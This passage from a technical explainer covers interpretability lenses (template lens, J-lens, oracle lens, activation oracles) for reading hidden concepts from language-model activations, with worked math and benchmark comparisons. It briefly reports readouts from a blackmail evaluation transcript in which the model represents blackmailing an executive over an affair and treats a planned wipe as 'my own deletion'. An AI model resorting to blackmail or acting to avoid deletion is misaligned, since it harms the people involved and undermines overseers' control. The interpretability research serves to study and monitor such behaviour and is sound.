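Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the passages share, such as breaking off mid-sentence. Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks directions in which activations vary widely regardless of the next word. It also amplifies directions in which activations hardly vary, and the term $\lambda I$ limits this amplification. Without it, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 would be multiplied by 10,000, and any noise there would dominate the template. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is about 99.

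The template lens takes the dot product of an activation with every template from the same layer and sorts the results. It does not use the unembedding matrix, which the J-lens needs to get from vectors to tokens.

### Why the covariance is in the formula

The template is what statisticians call a linear discriminant, a direction chosen to separate two groups of points. Suppose that activations just before $w$ follow a Gaussian distribution around $\mu_w$, that activations in other contexts follow one around $\mu$, and that both have covariance $\Sigma$. (With 12,700 words on the list, a single word barely affects the overall mean, so $\mu$ can stand for the other contexts.) The logarithm of how much better the first group explains an activation $h$ than the second is

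$$\tfrac12(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)-\tfrac12(h-\mu_w)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_w)=t_w^\top h+c_w$$

The quadratic terms in $h$ cancel because the two groups have the same covariance. This leaves the dot product with the template, with $\lambda = 0$, plus a constant $c_w$ that is the same for every activation. Under these assumptions, no other direction separates the two groups better.

A case with two coordinates shows what the covariance contributes. Let the overall mean be (0, 0) and let $\Sigma$ be diag(4, 1), so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. Let $\mu_w - \mu$ be (2, 1). Dividing each entry by its variance gives the template (0.5, 1). Two test activations then score as follows:

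| Activation | Score with the plain difference (2, 1) | Score with the template (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| B: (1, 2) | 4 | 2.5 |

The plain difference scores A far above B only because A has a large first coordinate, and activations vary widely in that coordinate. Measured in standard deviations, the word's mean is at (1, 1), A is at (2, 0) and B is at (0.5, 2). The dot products of A and B with (1, 1) are 2 and 2.5, which equal the template scores. Scoring with a template is therefore the same as whitening the space and then using the plain difference. The constant $c_w$ is −1 here, so A is about 2.7 times as likely to come from a context leading up to $w$ as from another context, and B about 4.5 times.

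### The resemblance to the J-lens

A template comes from averages of activations and a J-lens vector from averages of derivatives, so it isn't obvious that the two should have anything to do with each other. Gurnee and colleagues connect them through Stein's lemma. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then for any smooth function $g$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(h)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(h)(h-\mu)]$$

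In one dimension the proof takes a line. The Gaussian density $p$ has the slope $p'(h) = -(h-\mu)\,p(h)/\sigma^2$, and integration by parts gives

$$\int g'p = -\int g\,p' = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int g(h)(h-\mu)\,p(h)\,dh$$

So we can find a function's average slope from the covariance between its value and $h$, without computing any slopes.

Now let $g(h)$ be the probability that the model outputs $w$ next. The left-hand side is the direction that raises this probability most on average, which is close to what the J-lens computes for a single-token word. On the right-hand side, each activation's displacement from the mean is weighted by $g(h)$. The average of these weighted displacements is $P(w)(\mu_w - \mu)$, where $P(w)$ is the overall probability of $w$ and $\mu_w$ is the mean activation in contexts that lead to it. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives $P(w)\,t_w$, which has the same direction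 as the template $t_w$.

The assumptions don't hold exactly, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Activations are not Gaussian, and the probability of the next word doesn't depend on $h$ alone, because the later layers also draw on earlier positions in the text. A smaller discrepancy is that the J-lens differentiates the final residual vector rather than the output probabilities. The way the templates are built adds two more discrepancies. The J-lens averages over effects on all later positions, but every passage stops directly before its word, so a template concerns only what comes next. Also, Claude selects which passages count as leading up to $w$, whereas the lemma uses the target model's own probabilities.

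When the lemma fails, a template still captures a correlation, but it may no longer correspond to anything that makes the model output the word. For example, if Claude's passages for "waltz" often happened to end in "a", the template for "waltz" would partly detect "a".

The developer ec75hash tested the resemblance directly in *Template lens* (2026), a small replication on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. It covers 12 words, each with 52 passages for building the templates and 12 for testing. For the five words that are single tokens in this model, the median cosine between template and J-lens vector was 0.115, and the best values for individual words ranged from 0.18 to 0.33. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.014, so the resemblance is real but weak. The small sample is probably part of the reason it is weak. A template built from 624 passages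 must lie in the span of their centered activations, which has at most 623 dimensions, while a J-lens vector is not restricted to that span. More passages might bring the two closer together.

The same replication gives evidence that templates capture accidental features of the passages. Before any layer has run, the vector encodes only the last token of the passage. Templates built from these vectors still identified the right word out of 12 for 31% of the held-back passages, compared with 8% for guessing. This success must come from regularities in how the passages for each word end. Accuracy rose to 83% a little over halfway through the layers and 98% at the last layer, which suggests that templates from later layers also reflect something the model has computed.

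### Reading and swapping hidden words

The more important test is whether templates can find a word that the model uses but doesn't output. Gurnee and colleagues assembled 126 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, whose word is one to four tokens long, and counted how often each lens placed that word in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single-token words but much worse as the words got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. In the blackmail test, the template lens shows "blackmail" at the same position and layer where the J-lens shows "black" and "ext".

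A high rank shows that a direction is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, the researchers swap one concept for another and check whether the answer changes accordingly. They measure how much of each concept's direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. In a made-up example, an activation with 3 units of "Tchaikovsky" and 0.5 of "Beethoven" would end up with 0.5 of "Tchaikovsky" and 3 of "Beethoven".

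When prompted for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model normally answers "Russian". It answered "German" after the researchers swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" across the middle layers. The reverse swap on a prompt about Beethoven changed the answer from "German" to "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" changed neither answer. Across 112 pairs of concepts, 53 of them single tokens and 59 longer, the J-lens's success rate was considerably lower for the longer concepts, but the template lens's was not.

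Neither lens is clearly better for single-token words. On these prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping, but the results were reversed on another set with 50 single-token intermediates. The advantage of templates therefore seems to come from which words they can cover, rather than from better directions for the words both lenses cover.

The replication by ec75hash found a similar pattern by length. The figures are for layer 60 of 64 and the 144 held-back passages:

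| Tokens in the word | Template lens: right word ranked first of 12 | J-lens: first token in the top ten of 248,320 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

Only the trends can be compared across columns, because coming first among 12 words is much easier than reaching the top ten of a whole vocabulary. The last two rows are based on only two words each. The task was easier than that of Gurnee and colleagues, because the hidden word here was the next word in passages of the kind used to build the templates.

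ec75hash replicated the swap only in part, using a cruder method that adds the difference between two words' mean activations. At two settings, this changed the model's answer for the birthplace of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russia to Germany. The reverse swap brought *The Nutcracker* into the text but didn't change the answer. A control swap of "fire" for "mirror" also disturbed the output, though it should have had no effect on an unrelated question.

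### Where the readouts go wrong

The template lens sometimes shows the final answer in early layers, where the J-lens shows the intermediate step. The tuned lens has the same fault. Gurnee and colleagues point out that both methods fit a linear predictor of the model's output. Such a predictor can use any early sign of the answer, including the wording of the question, long before the model has computed it. So an answer that appears early in a template readout is poor evidence of when the model reached it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding some causal measurement to the method would help.

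The template lens also does worse than the J-lens at predicting the next word, even though it is a next-word predictor. The test used transcripts in which the model's next word was on the template list. At the final layer, where the model has almost chosen its next token, that word was in the template lens's top ten only 67% of the time. Normalizing the activation first, as the model does at that point, helped somewhat.

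A few words also appear near the top for a large share of transcripts to which they have no evident connection. Gurnee and colleagues delete these words from the list and admit that this is not a principled solution. One possible cause, based on the discriminant formula, is that a plain dot product leaves out the constant $c_w$, which differs from word to word. If a template points along the large component that all activations share, its word will get a high score everywhere. ec75hash's correction would deal with this. It records each template's average score and standard deviation over 3,936 positions of ordinary encyclopedia text, then reports every new score as a number of standard deviations above that average.

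With this correction, a second set of 175 templates detected four concepts that the prompts implied but never named, including procrastination and vertigo, at 10 to 16 standard deviations. The concepts appeared at the tokens where the text implied them. They did not appear in readings taken only at the positions just before the answer, so whether a template readout succeeds can depend on which positions are read.

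A passage that Claude or another model wrote to lead up to a word may also fail to make that word a likely next token for the target model. In ec75hash, 13 of the 175 words, including "infiltrate" and "scheming", were rarely among the target model's 50 most likely next tokens at the end of their own passages, and their templates responded erratically. Keeping only the passages where the word was a likely next token lowered accuracy because too few were left. Some templates also respond to the wrong sense of a word. The template for "bluff", for example, scored highly at "cliff".

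### Choosing and scoring the list

Someone has to choose the list before any reading starts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026), a collection from the account camilablank, provides a large public set for Qwen3.6-27B, with 13,174 entries at each of the model's 64 layers. Most are common words, but the set also includes names and other multi-token concepts, such as "New Zealand" and "ice cream". An extended version adds 557 phrases, for a total of 13,731. Entries can be as loose as "what this means", so the method isn't limited to single words. But a phrase that isn't on the list can never appear in a readout, however strongly the activation represents it.

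Adding a word to the list takes a few hundred passages, each run through the target model. At 300 passages per word, a list of 12,700 words requires 3.8 million passages. The J-lens gets the directions for its entire vocabulary from one set of gradient computations per layer. But a finished template takes little compute to use, and anyone who has the stored covariance can add a word without rebuilding the other templates.

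The public templates also differ from the original method in how they are scored. The score is the cosine between template and activation instead of the dot product, so a template's length does not affect its score. In the worked example, activation B is (1, 2) and the template for $w$ is (0.5, 1). If a second word has the template (2, 1), it ranks above $w$ by dot product (4 against 2.5) but below it by cosine (0.8 against 1.0). Two people with the same templates and the same activation can therefore get different top words if they use different scores, and neither score is clearly the right one.

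### A benchmark on concepts of several tokens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) compares the template lens with its own method, Concept Lens, on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts and five open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt describes a concept without naming it and leaves a blank for something related to it. In one prompt, the blank is the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity is so strong that light can't escape. The model should first infer "black hole" and then answer "event horizon". Each hidden concept is two to four tokens long. A method succeeds if it ranks the concept in its top ten at any layer within a range fixed beforehand for each model.

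On average over the five models, the template lens succeeded on 21.7% of the prompts. Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens.

Concept Lens draws up candidates for each prompt instead of using a stored list. It takes tokens from the top 100 of the J-lens readout as possible first tokens of a concept, such as "black". It then gives the target model the original prompt with one of these tokens, and the model completes the concept, for example as "black hole". The method keeps up to 25 candidates at each layer. To get a direction for a candidate, it inserts the candidate into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." It subtracts the typical activation at each position in this sentence and averages the results, which should leave the trace of the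 remembered concept. It passes both this vector and the activation under study through the J-lens and compares their directions. The method ranks the candidates together with single tokens from the model's vocabulary.

*R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) introduces the R-lens, a J-lens with small changes to how gradients flow backward through the model, such as treating the normalization factors as constants, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. The changes mostly help in early layers. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. The J-lens therefore misses at least some of the content present in early layers, which may help explain why its readouts there are noisy.

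Is the comparison fair to the template lens? The researchers took some care over the list. They chose 38,400 entries from the dictionary database WordNet, three times as many as in a list of the original size, and had 200 passages written for each. Even so, the list contained only 25.7% of the hidden concepts. Over a third of the prompts concern people, places or organizations, and a dictionary has few of those. If a concept was missing, the template lens failed automatically. Separating this from the quality of the ranking changes the picture:

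| Method | Concept available as a candidate | Concept in the top ten | Top-ten rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 84% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 84% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 88% |

These are averages over the five models, and the last column is the second divided by the first. The template lens's rate on available concepts ranges from 77% to 91% across models. The difference between the template lens and the J-lens version of Concept Lens therefore comes almost entirely from which concepts each had available.

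The concepts on the list may have been easier ones, though. Gong and colleagues also ran a version in which they always added the right concept to the candidates. The template lens then averaged 74%, against 89% and 90% for the two versions of Concept Lens. This is better evidence that the template lens's directions are worse, but the conditions were still unequal. The right template competed with tens of thousands of other stored templates, while the right candidate in Concept Lens competed with at most 25 others in addition to the vocabulary.

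The scoring rule may have put templates at a further disadvantage. A template is a detector, meant to be multiplied directly with an activation, but Gong and colleagues treat it like an activation and pass it through the J-lens before comparing. That suits their own concept vectors, which are averages of activations. For templates, it differs from the method Gurnee and colleagues proposed, and it could do better or worse than the original.

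Much of Concept Lens's wider coverage comes from the prompt, whereas the template lens receives only the activation. A model given the description of a black hole can often name the concept without a lens. When Gong and colleagues had the model propose candidates from the prompt alone and used the R-lens only to score them, the right concept was still in the top ten for 47% of prompts on average. On Qwen3.6-27B, this version did better than the full method, at 53% against 40%.

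Its ranking does depend on the activation, however. The prompts come in pairs that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. The researchers kept a pair's candidates fixed and replaced one prompt's activation with the other's. Before the swap, the prompt's own concept ranked in the top ten candidates for 61% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model. After the swap, that share fell to between 1% and 11%. The activation therefore largely determines which candidates rank highest, even though the prompt supplies many of them.

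In this benchmark, a model might get from the description to the answer without ever representing the intermediate concept, in which case a lens that doesn't find the concept is right. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which affects every method in the benchmark, but nobody knows how many of the 2,400 prompts it applies to.

Their swap experiment is harder to reconcile with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that template swaps were about as effective as J-lens swaps. They removed one concept's direction from the activations and added another's, counting a clean success when the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old answer left it. Template swaps succeeded cleanly in 1% to 10% of trials, depending on the model, and swaps with Concept Lens's vectors in 16% to 59%. The two studies used different models, procedures and definitions of success, so neither result refutes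 the other.

Part of the explanation may be that the best direction for detecting a word is not always the best one to add. In the worked example, activations that lead up to $w$ are shifted by (2, 1), but the template points along (0.5, 1). The template is better for recognizing $w$, but adding it moves an activation mainly along the second coordinate, while the activations that lead up to $w$ shift mainly along the first. An average of activations, such as Concept Lens uses, may therefore be a worse detector but a better direction to add.

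Tripling the list from 12,800 to 38,400 entries raised the share of hidden concepts it contained from 10.8% to 25.7%, so most were still missing. For Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers estimated that the longer list would require 20 to 30 hours on an A100 processor and $1,500 to $2,000 for the passages. That is practical for words and common names, but the number of possible phrases grows rapidly with their length. The oracle lens therefore uses templates as training examples for a model that can produce a direction for any phrase.

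## The oracle lens and its freely chosen phrases

In the oracle lens, a trained model writes a few phrases for each activation instead of choosing them from a fixed list. The user sets only how many phrases to ask for and how many tokens each should have. Every phrase has a direction, as in the template lens, and a weighted sum of these directions approximates part of the activation.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the method requires fine-tuning two additional models, a reconstructor that turns a phrase into a direction and an oracle that writes phrases when given an activation. Gurnee and colleagues built this pair for Claude Haiku 4.5. An outside project under the account agu18dec has published several versions for the open model Qwen3.6-27B and gives more detail about the training.

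### Training the reconstructor

Building a template for "photosynthesis" takes a few hundred passages written to lead up to that word. Most phrases of four or more tokens rarely recur in ordinary text, and writing passages for each would be impractical. Gurnee and colleagues instead train a model to map phrases to template vectors. The training phrases come from replies by the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays, so they are typical of the model's output.

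*oracle-lens-data* documents how the outside project does this. Qwen3.6-27B wrote replies in about 1.5 million conversations, and the project then cut spans of 1 to 32 tokens from these replies, around 35 per conversation. The reconstructor receives a span and has to predict the activation at the token just before it, when the model was about to write the span.

Each of these activations contains details of one particular conversation, which the reconstructor can't predict because it receives only the span. The prediction with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of the activations that come before that span, which is also the main component of a template. Rare phrases such as "this dose is toxic" and "that amount is dangerous" may each appear only once in the reconstructor's training data, but since it is a language model that represents them similarly, training on one probably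 improves its prediction for the other. The same effect should let it produce reasonable vectors for phrases it wasn't trained on.

The oracle lens needs directions it can add, whereas a template is built to detect. After whitening, one vector can be used for both. In the two-coordinate example from the template lens, the shift before the word and the best detector both become (1, 1). The outside project trains its reconstructor in whitened coordinates, and Gurnee and colleagues report their results as a share of whitened variance.

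The researchers freeze the reconstructor before reinforcement learning begins, so a phrase's vector stays the same however the oracle learns to use it. In an NLA, by contrast, the reconstructor keeps adapting to how the verbalizer writes.

### Training the oracle

Gong and colleagues next use the reconstructor to build a dictionary of phrase directions. A search decomposes each training activation into a few dictionary phrases, and the oracle learns to write these phrases from the activation. Reinforcement learning then refines the oracle. The oracle proposes phrases for an activation, the frozen reconstructor turns them into vectors, and the reward depends on how much of the activation a sum of these vectors with non-negative weights can explain.

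The reinforcement learning stage can correct a weakness in the supervised stage. If the search picked "delete keys while iterating" and the oracle writes "removing keys during iteration", supervised training treats the answer as wrong, although the two phrases probably have almost the same vector. A reward based on reconstruction would score them almost equally. It would also discourage the oracle from writing both, because the second would add little to the sum.

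In *Oracle Lens*, one of the public versions, the prompt has a placeholder for the activation and asks for a given number of phrases of an exact length, with the most important first. These oracles went through only the supervised stage of training. With eight phrases, the decompositions they learned from explain 48.3% of the whitened variance, while the single-layer oracles reached between 15.4% and 18.8% on activations outside the training set. These scores are far above chance, since one random direction in a whitened space of 5,120 dimensions explains about 0.02%. But they are well under half of the 48.3% that the search achieved, so the freedom to write any phrase did not make up for the difficulty of finding the right ones. More training examples helped only a little, with scores of 15.7% for 10,000 examples, 18.3% for 100,000 and 17.9% for 200,000.

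*Oracle Lens (AO)* adds reinforcement learning to a different supervised oracle from the same project. It uses GRPO, as the open NLAs do, and samples 64 lists for each activation. The explained share rose from 12.0% to 15.5% after 600 steps. This oracle's reward counts at most four concepts, so its score isn't comparable with those for eight phrases. Anthropic's oracle for Haiku 4.5 explained 31% after reinforcement learning.

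The oracle in that experiment had learned its task without a search. *local-workspace* (2026), the project's archive, keeps the search-based version under the name "Dictionary OLens" and stores the newer ones separately. *oracle-lens-ao-checkpoints* describes the newer design, in which the reconstructor turns a span of text into a vector and the oracle learns to write the span from that vector. This is simpler, but each training vector represents a single span, whereas a real activation may combine several concepts. The archive also has a version trained on real activations. "Oracle lens" therefore covers several training methods, and results for one version may not hold for another.

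### From phrases to weights

To read an activation $h$, one samples $K$ phrases from the oracle and passes each through the reconstructor, which gives the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$. The last step finds the weights that bring their sum as close as possible to the activation:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_K\ge 0}\ \lVert h-(a_1v_1+\dots+a_Kv_K)\rVert^2$$

This is non-negative least squares. It uses the original activation, so the weights don't depend on the order in which the oracle wrote the phrases or on the probabilities it assigned them.

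Suppose the activation is (3, 1, 2), measured from the mean. The oracle proposes "the train was cancelled", with the vector (1, 0, 0), and "cancelled because of snow", with the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Only the second vector has a second coordinate, so its weight must satisfy $0.8a_2=1$, which gives $a_2=1.25$. This already contributes 0.75 to the first coordinate, and the first phrase has to supply the remaining 2.25. The sum is

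$$2.25\,(1,0,0)+1.25\,(0.6,0.8,0)=(3,1,0)$$

The error is (0, 0, 2), with a squared length of 4. The activation's squared length is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, so the two phrases explain 10/14 of it, or about 71%. Both phrases are zero in the third coordinate, so no choice of weights could recover that part.

Scoring each phrase separately, as the template lens does, would give dot products of 3 and 2.6. Using these as weights would count the overlap between the phrases twice. The weighted sum would be (4.56, 2.08, 0), with a squared error of 7.6 instead of 4.

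If the activation were (3, −1, 2) instead, matching its first two coordinates exactly would require weights of 3.75 and −1.25. Negative weights are not allowed, so "cancelled because of snow" gets a weight of zero. The other weight has to be fitted again, because 3.75 was only right in combination with −1.25. It becomes 3, the sum becomes (3, 0, 0), and the explained share falls from 10/14 to 9/14.

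The phrase that dropped out has a positive dot product with the activation, 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, and the template lens would give it a positive score. It gets no weight here because the other phrase accounts for everything the two phrases have in common, and the rest of the activation points away from the dropped phrase. A phrase with zero weight therefore adds nothing to the others on the list, but its concept may still be present in the activation.

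### Readouts from Haiku 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues show readouts for nine prompts, each taken at a single token and about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Each readout has ten four-token phrases. They trained the oracle only on activations from the Assistant's turns, but many of the examples come from text that the Assistant did not write.

One of these is the blackmail transcript, which involves an executive's affair. At the word "as" in an email's sign-off, the oracle wrote "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". The template lens can name blackmail, but a single word doesn't show who might blackmail whom, or with what. The oracle's phrases supply most of those details. With 16 tokens per phrase, the oracle writes nearly complete sentences, such as "blackmail or expose his personal life to make him change his behavior".

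In another prompt, a user states an unsafe dose of acetaminophen and then begins a follow-up request. At the first word of that request, "Can", the phrases include "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!". The Assistant has not yet replied, so the model appears to have detected the danger while still processing the user's message. The first phrase is odd by itself but would fit after "could". Phrases with a fixed number of tokens often start or stop mid-sentence.

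The buggy-code prompt contains a function that deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it. At the indentation before the function's return statement, the oracle wrote "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". The first phrase describes the bug precisely. The second is close to Python's error message for this bug, but Python raises a RuntimeError, not a TypeError. Haiku 4.5's activations may have encoded the wrong error type, or the oracle may have introduced the mistake. The readout alone doesn't show which happened, so it can't establish which error the model represented.

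Gurnee and colleagues picked the phrases they found interesting, so these examples show what the oracle lens can produce but not how often. For seven of the prompts, they used a single readout made without random sampling. For the other two, which concern a forbidden thought and a choice against the model's preferences, they chose the readout with the best reconstruction from five.

### Upcoming text and commentary

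At most positions, the phrases look like guesses at the next words. For example, after "for k" in a block of code, the oracle produced ", v in list(d.items()". This is expected because each phrase's vector stands for the activations that come just before that phrase.

At periods, newlines and the tags that close a message, the phrases are often comments on the situation instead, sometimes in the first person. The difference is clearest when the phrases are long. In the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system will be wiped. The error message in the buggy-code prompt is another example, since it appeared where the model was about to write a return statement.

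Gurnee and colleagues sampled the model's continuations from the same positions to check whether it was about to write such comments. After the timestamp it wrote "2 hours ago", and after the indentation it wrote "return d". None of the continuations contained the commentary, so the oracle was not simply predicting the next words at these positions.

Their tentative explanation is that the activations themselves differ between delimiters and other tokens, since the oracle's reward depends only on reconstruction and nothing in its training marks delimiters as special. The directions for likely upcoming text may best explain the verbalizable part of the activation at most tokens, while the directions for text about the situation may do so at delimiters.

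Another possible cause is the training data. In an Assistant reply, a period or newline is usually followed by a new sentence, often a remark about the user's situation. The oracle could have learned to write such remarks for any activation that resembles one at a delimiter, even in someone else's email, where the real next words are quite different. This could explain why the phrases take the form of comments, but the reference to "my own deletion" must still depend on something in the activation. The outside project has trained reconstructors on Assistant replies and on continuations of web documents, so one could test how much the commentary depends on the kind of text.

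Some independent evidence supports the idea that models store different information at delimiters. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda describes work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia that applied the J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B. They found four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", in readouts on ambiguous text such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. These tokens appeared much more often at punctuation than elsewhere. They were strongest at paragraph breaks in encyclopedia text and at newlines in chats. Pushing activations away from these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognize puns and other wordplay.

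The J-lens has no trained oracle that could have picked up a habit from Assistant replies, so the result favors the explanation that the pattern comes from the activations. Nanda connects the result to the hypothesis that models use punctuation to summarize what came before. But the findings are preliminary, according to the review, and concern four tokens in a different model. The evidence for the split in Haiku 4.5 is a set of individual examples, with no count of how often commentary appears at delimiters and elsewhere.

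### A comparison with Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues compared the oracle lens with their own method, Concept Lens, on the 2,400 prompts with hidden concepts that they had used for the template lens. Anthropic has not released the Haiku oracle, so they used a public one for Qwen3.6-27B that reads the output of layer 44. Concept Lens read the same activation, and each method could return up to ten answers per prompt.

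The oracle lens produces phrases while Concept Lens ranks concept names, so the researchers scored the answers in two ways. The lenient score counts a success if the concept's name appears anywhere in one of the ten answers, and the strict score counts one only if an answer is the name alone.

| Method | Name appears in an answer | Answer is exactly the name |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 1.08% | 1.08% |
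| Concept Lens with R-lens | 2.79% | 2.79% |
| Oracle lens | 2.17% | 0.38% |

All the rates are very low, probably mainly because the comparison used layer 44, where there was little for any method to find. In this model, the first tokens of hidden concepts mostly become readable between layers 50 and 60. When finding the concept at any layer in a wider range counted as success, Concept Lens with the R-lens succeeded for 40% of the prompts.

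Out of 2,400 prompts, the lenient rates correspond to 26 successes for the J-lens version, 67 for the R-lens version and 52 for the oracle lens. The R-lens version's lead of 15 prompts over the oracle lens could easily be chance. The oracle lens's lead over the J-lens version is more solid, since it succeeded twice as often. The oracle lens's strict score is not very informative, because the oracle writes phrases of a set length, so we wouldn't expect it to output a bare name.

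The test conditions also favored Concept Lens. It receives the prompt's text when it draws up candidates, while the oracle lens has only the activation. The lenient score still requires the exact name, so a phrase like "light cannot escape it" would not count for a black hole. The public oracle may also have been weaker than a fully trained one, because Gong and colleagues probably used one of the layer-44 oracles from *Oracle Lens*, or a similar one, and those were trained without reinforcement learning. A fairer test would use a layer between 50 and 60 and accept paraphrases.

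The difference in computing time and storage is clearer. Gong and colleagues estimate from trial runs that building the public oracle lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on A100 processors, roughly a hundred times as long as building the template lens. The oracle lens's files take up 169 GiB, compared with 43 GiB for the template lens. The oracle lens takes about 5.1 seconds to read a prompt at a single layer, while Concept Lens covers 52 layers in 4.4 seconds and the template lens needs 0.56 seconds.

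Covering more layers may not multiply the training compute, however, because a single oracle can apparently read much of the model. One of the oracles in *Oracle Lens* reads every fourth layer from 20 to 60 and explains 17.8% of the whitened variance on average, about as much as the oracles trained for one layer.

### What a weighted list can express

Each readout from Haiku 4.5 has ten phrases of four tokens, or 40 tokens in all, compared with about 500 in a description from one of the Claude NLAs. The shorter format omits much of what an NLA writes, including the introduction, the summary of the genre and the argument connecting one claim to the next.

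In exchange, because the oracle lens adds the phrases' vectors together, one can measure what each phrase contributes. In the example with the activation (3, 1, 2), deleting "cancelled because of snow" and refitting the remaining weight raises the squared error from 4 to 5. Deleting "the train was cancelled" instead raises it to 7.24, so this phrase matters more. Deleting a claim from an NLA's description gives a less clear answer, because the effect can depend on how the other claims are worded.

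Individual weights can be misleading when phrases are similar. If "the train was cancelled" and "they cancelled the train" had the same vector, weights of 2 and 0 would fit exactly as well as 1 and 1, so only their total would be meaningful. A low weight may therefore belong to a concept that is strongly present but listed in several wordings.

A phrase can express a relation between the things it mentions, as "blackmail him by revealing" does, but a sum of phrases doesn't express how the phrases relate to each other. For example, a readout containing "the bank will fail" and "he told the investors" might mean that he told the investors the bank would fail, or that he told them something else while knowing that it would. The sum is the same in either case. If the activation represents the difference, that difference is left in the unexplained remainder unless the oracle finds one phrase that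 covers it. Longer phrases can express more of these relations, but they are rarer in the reconstructor's training data, and their vectors may be less accurate.

*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) offers some evidence on what current oracles miss. It tested a later oracle from the outside project, which writes free text without weights, on Qwen3.6-27B. Each test used ten samples from the activation at the last token of a piece of buggy code. One function ships three orders of 4 units from a stock of 10 and ends up at −2, although no number in the code has a minus sign before it. The oracle wrote a negative result in nine of the ten samples, and the exact value in one of those nine. For a corrected version of the code, it wrote positive results.

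It did much worse when the error was in how parts of the code were connected. One function charged a shipping fee to exactly the customers who should have got free shipping. The samples mentioned shipping costs and discounts but did not hint at an error. No sample in the test explained why a bug occurred. The format can't be the only reason, since an explanation could have been written in free text, and Haiku's oracle named the mechanism of a bug in a four-token phrase.

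The page attributes such failures to the oracle, because Qwen could predict the faulty output and explain the bug when asked. But this doesn't show that the explanation was already present in the activation at the end of the code, since Qwen may have worked it out only after being asked.

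## Activation oracles and prompt patching, which answer without reconstructing

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It differs from an oracle lens, whose phrases have to add up to part of the activation. Patchscopes and SelfIE are older methods that insert an activation into a prompt and let a copy of the model respond, with no extra training. None of these methods turns its words back into a vector, so none has a reconstruction error or a fraction of variance explained. Researchers can score them only on questions whose answers they already know. Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes a method that does rebuild the activation and is a kind of NLA despite its name.

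### From prompt patching to trained oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE both use a prompt with a placeholder token and overwrite the model's vector at that position with the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reimplements both for comparison, using one placeholder for Patchscopes and copying the same activation into five consecutive placeholders for SelfIE. SelfIE's original prompt is a request for a summary, but the prompt in either method can also be a question. Neither method requires training, but a model that has never received a middle-layer activation in this position may be unable to interpret it. The NLA's developers encountered this problem when they tried to train without a warm start.

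In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they also call LatentQA. They fine-tuned the model on a dataset of activations with matching questions and answers. The activations come from conversations generated by a language model, and the answers follow from the instructions in those conversations. For example, if a system prompt tells an assistant to act like a pirate, the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone is clear, even if the activations come from a later part of the conversation.

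Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LatentQA models on much more varied data and gave them their present name. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small adapter. Its prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After an early layer of the oracle, each activation $v$ is added to the vector $h$ already at its placeholder:

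$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ and adds it to $h$, so only the direction of $v$ matters. If $h$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v$ is (0, 50), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 0.5) would give the same result, so activations from different layers and models need no separate calibration. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h$, as earlier work had done, but at this layer the activations grew about 100,000-fold in length during training.

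The training set has about a million examples. About 64,000 are system-prompt questions from LatentQA. Another 336,000 turn seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle predicts a run of tokens just before or just after the activations it receives. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. With the total held at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on a mixture that included text prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on questions.

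Training took about 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Reinforcement learning for the NLA took 576 processor-hours on Gemma-3-27B, which is less than half the size of Llama-3.3-70B.

### Four auditing tasks

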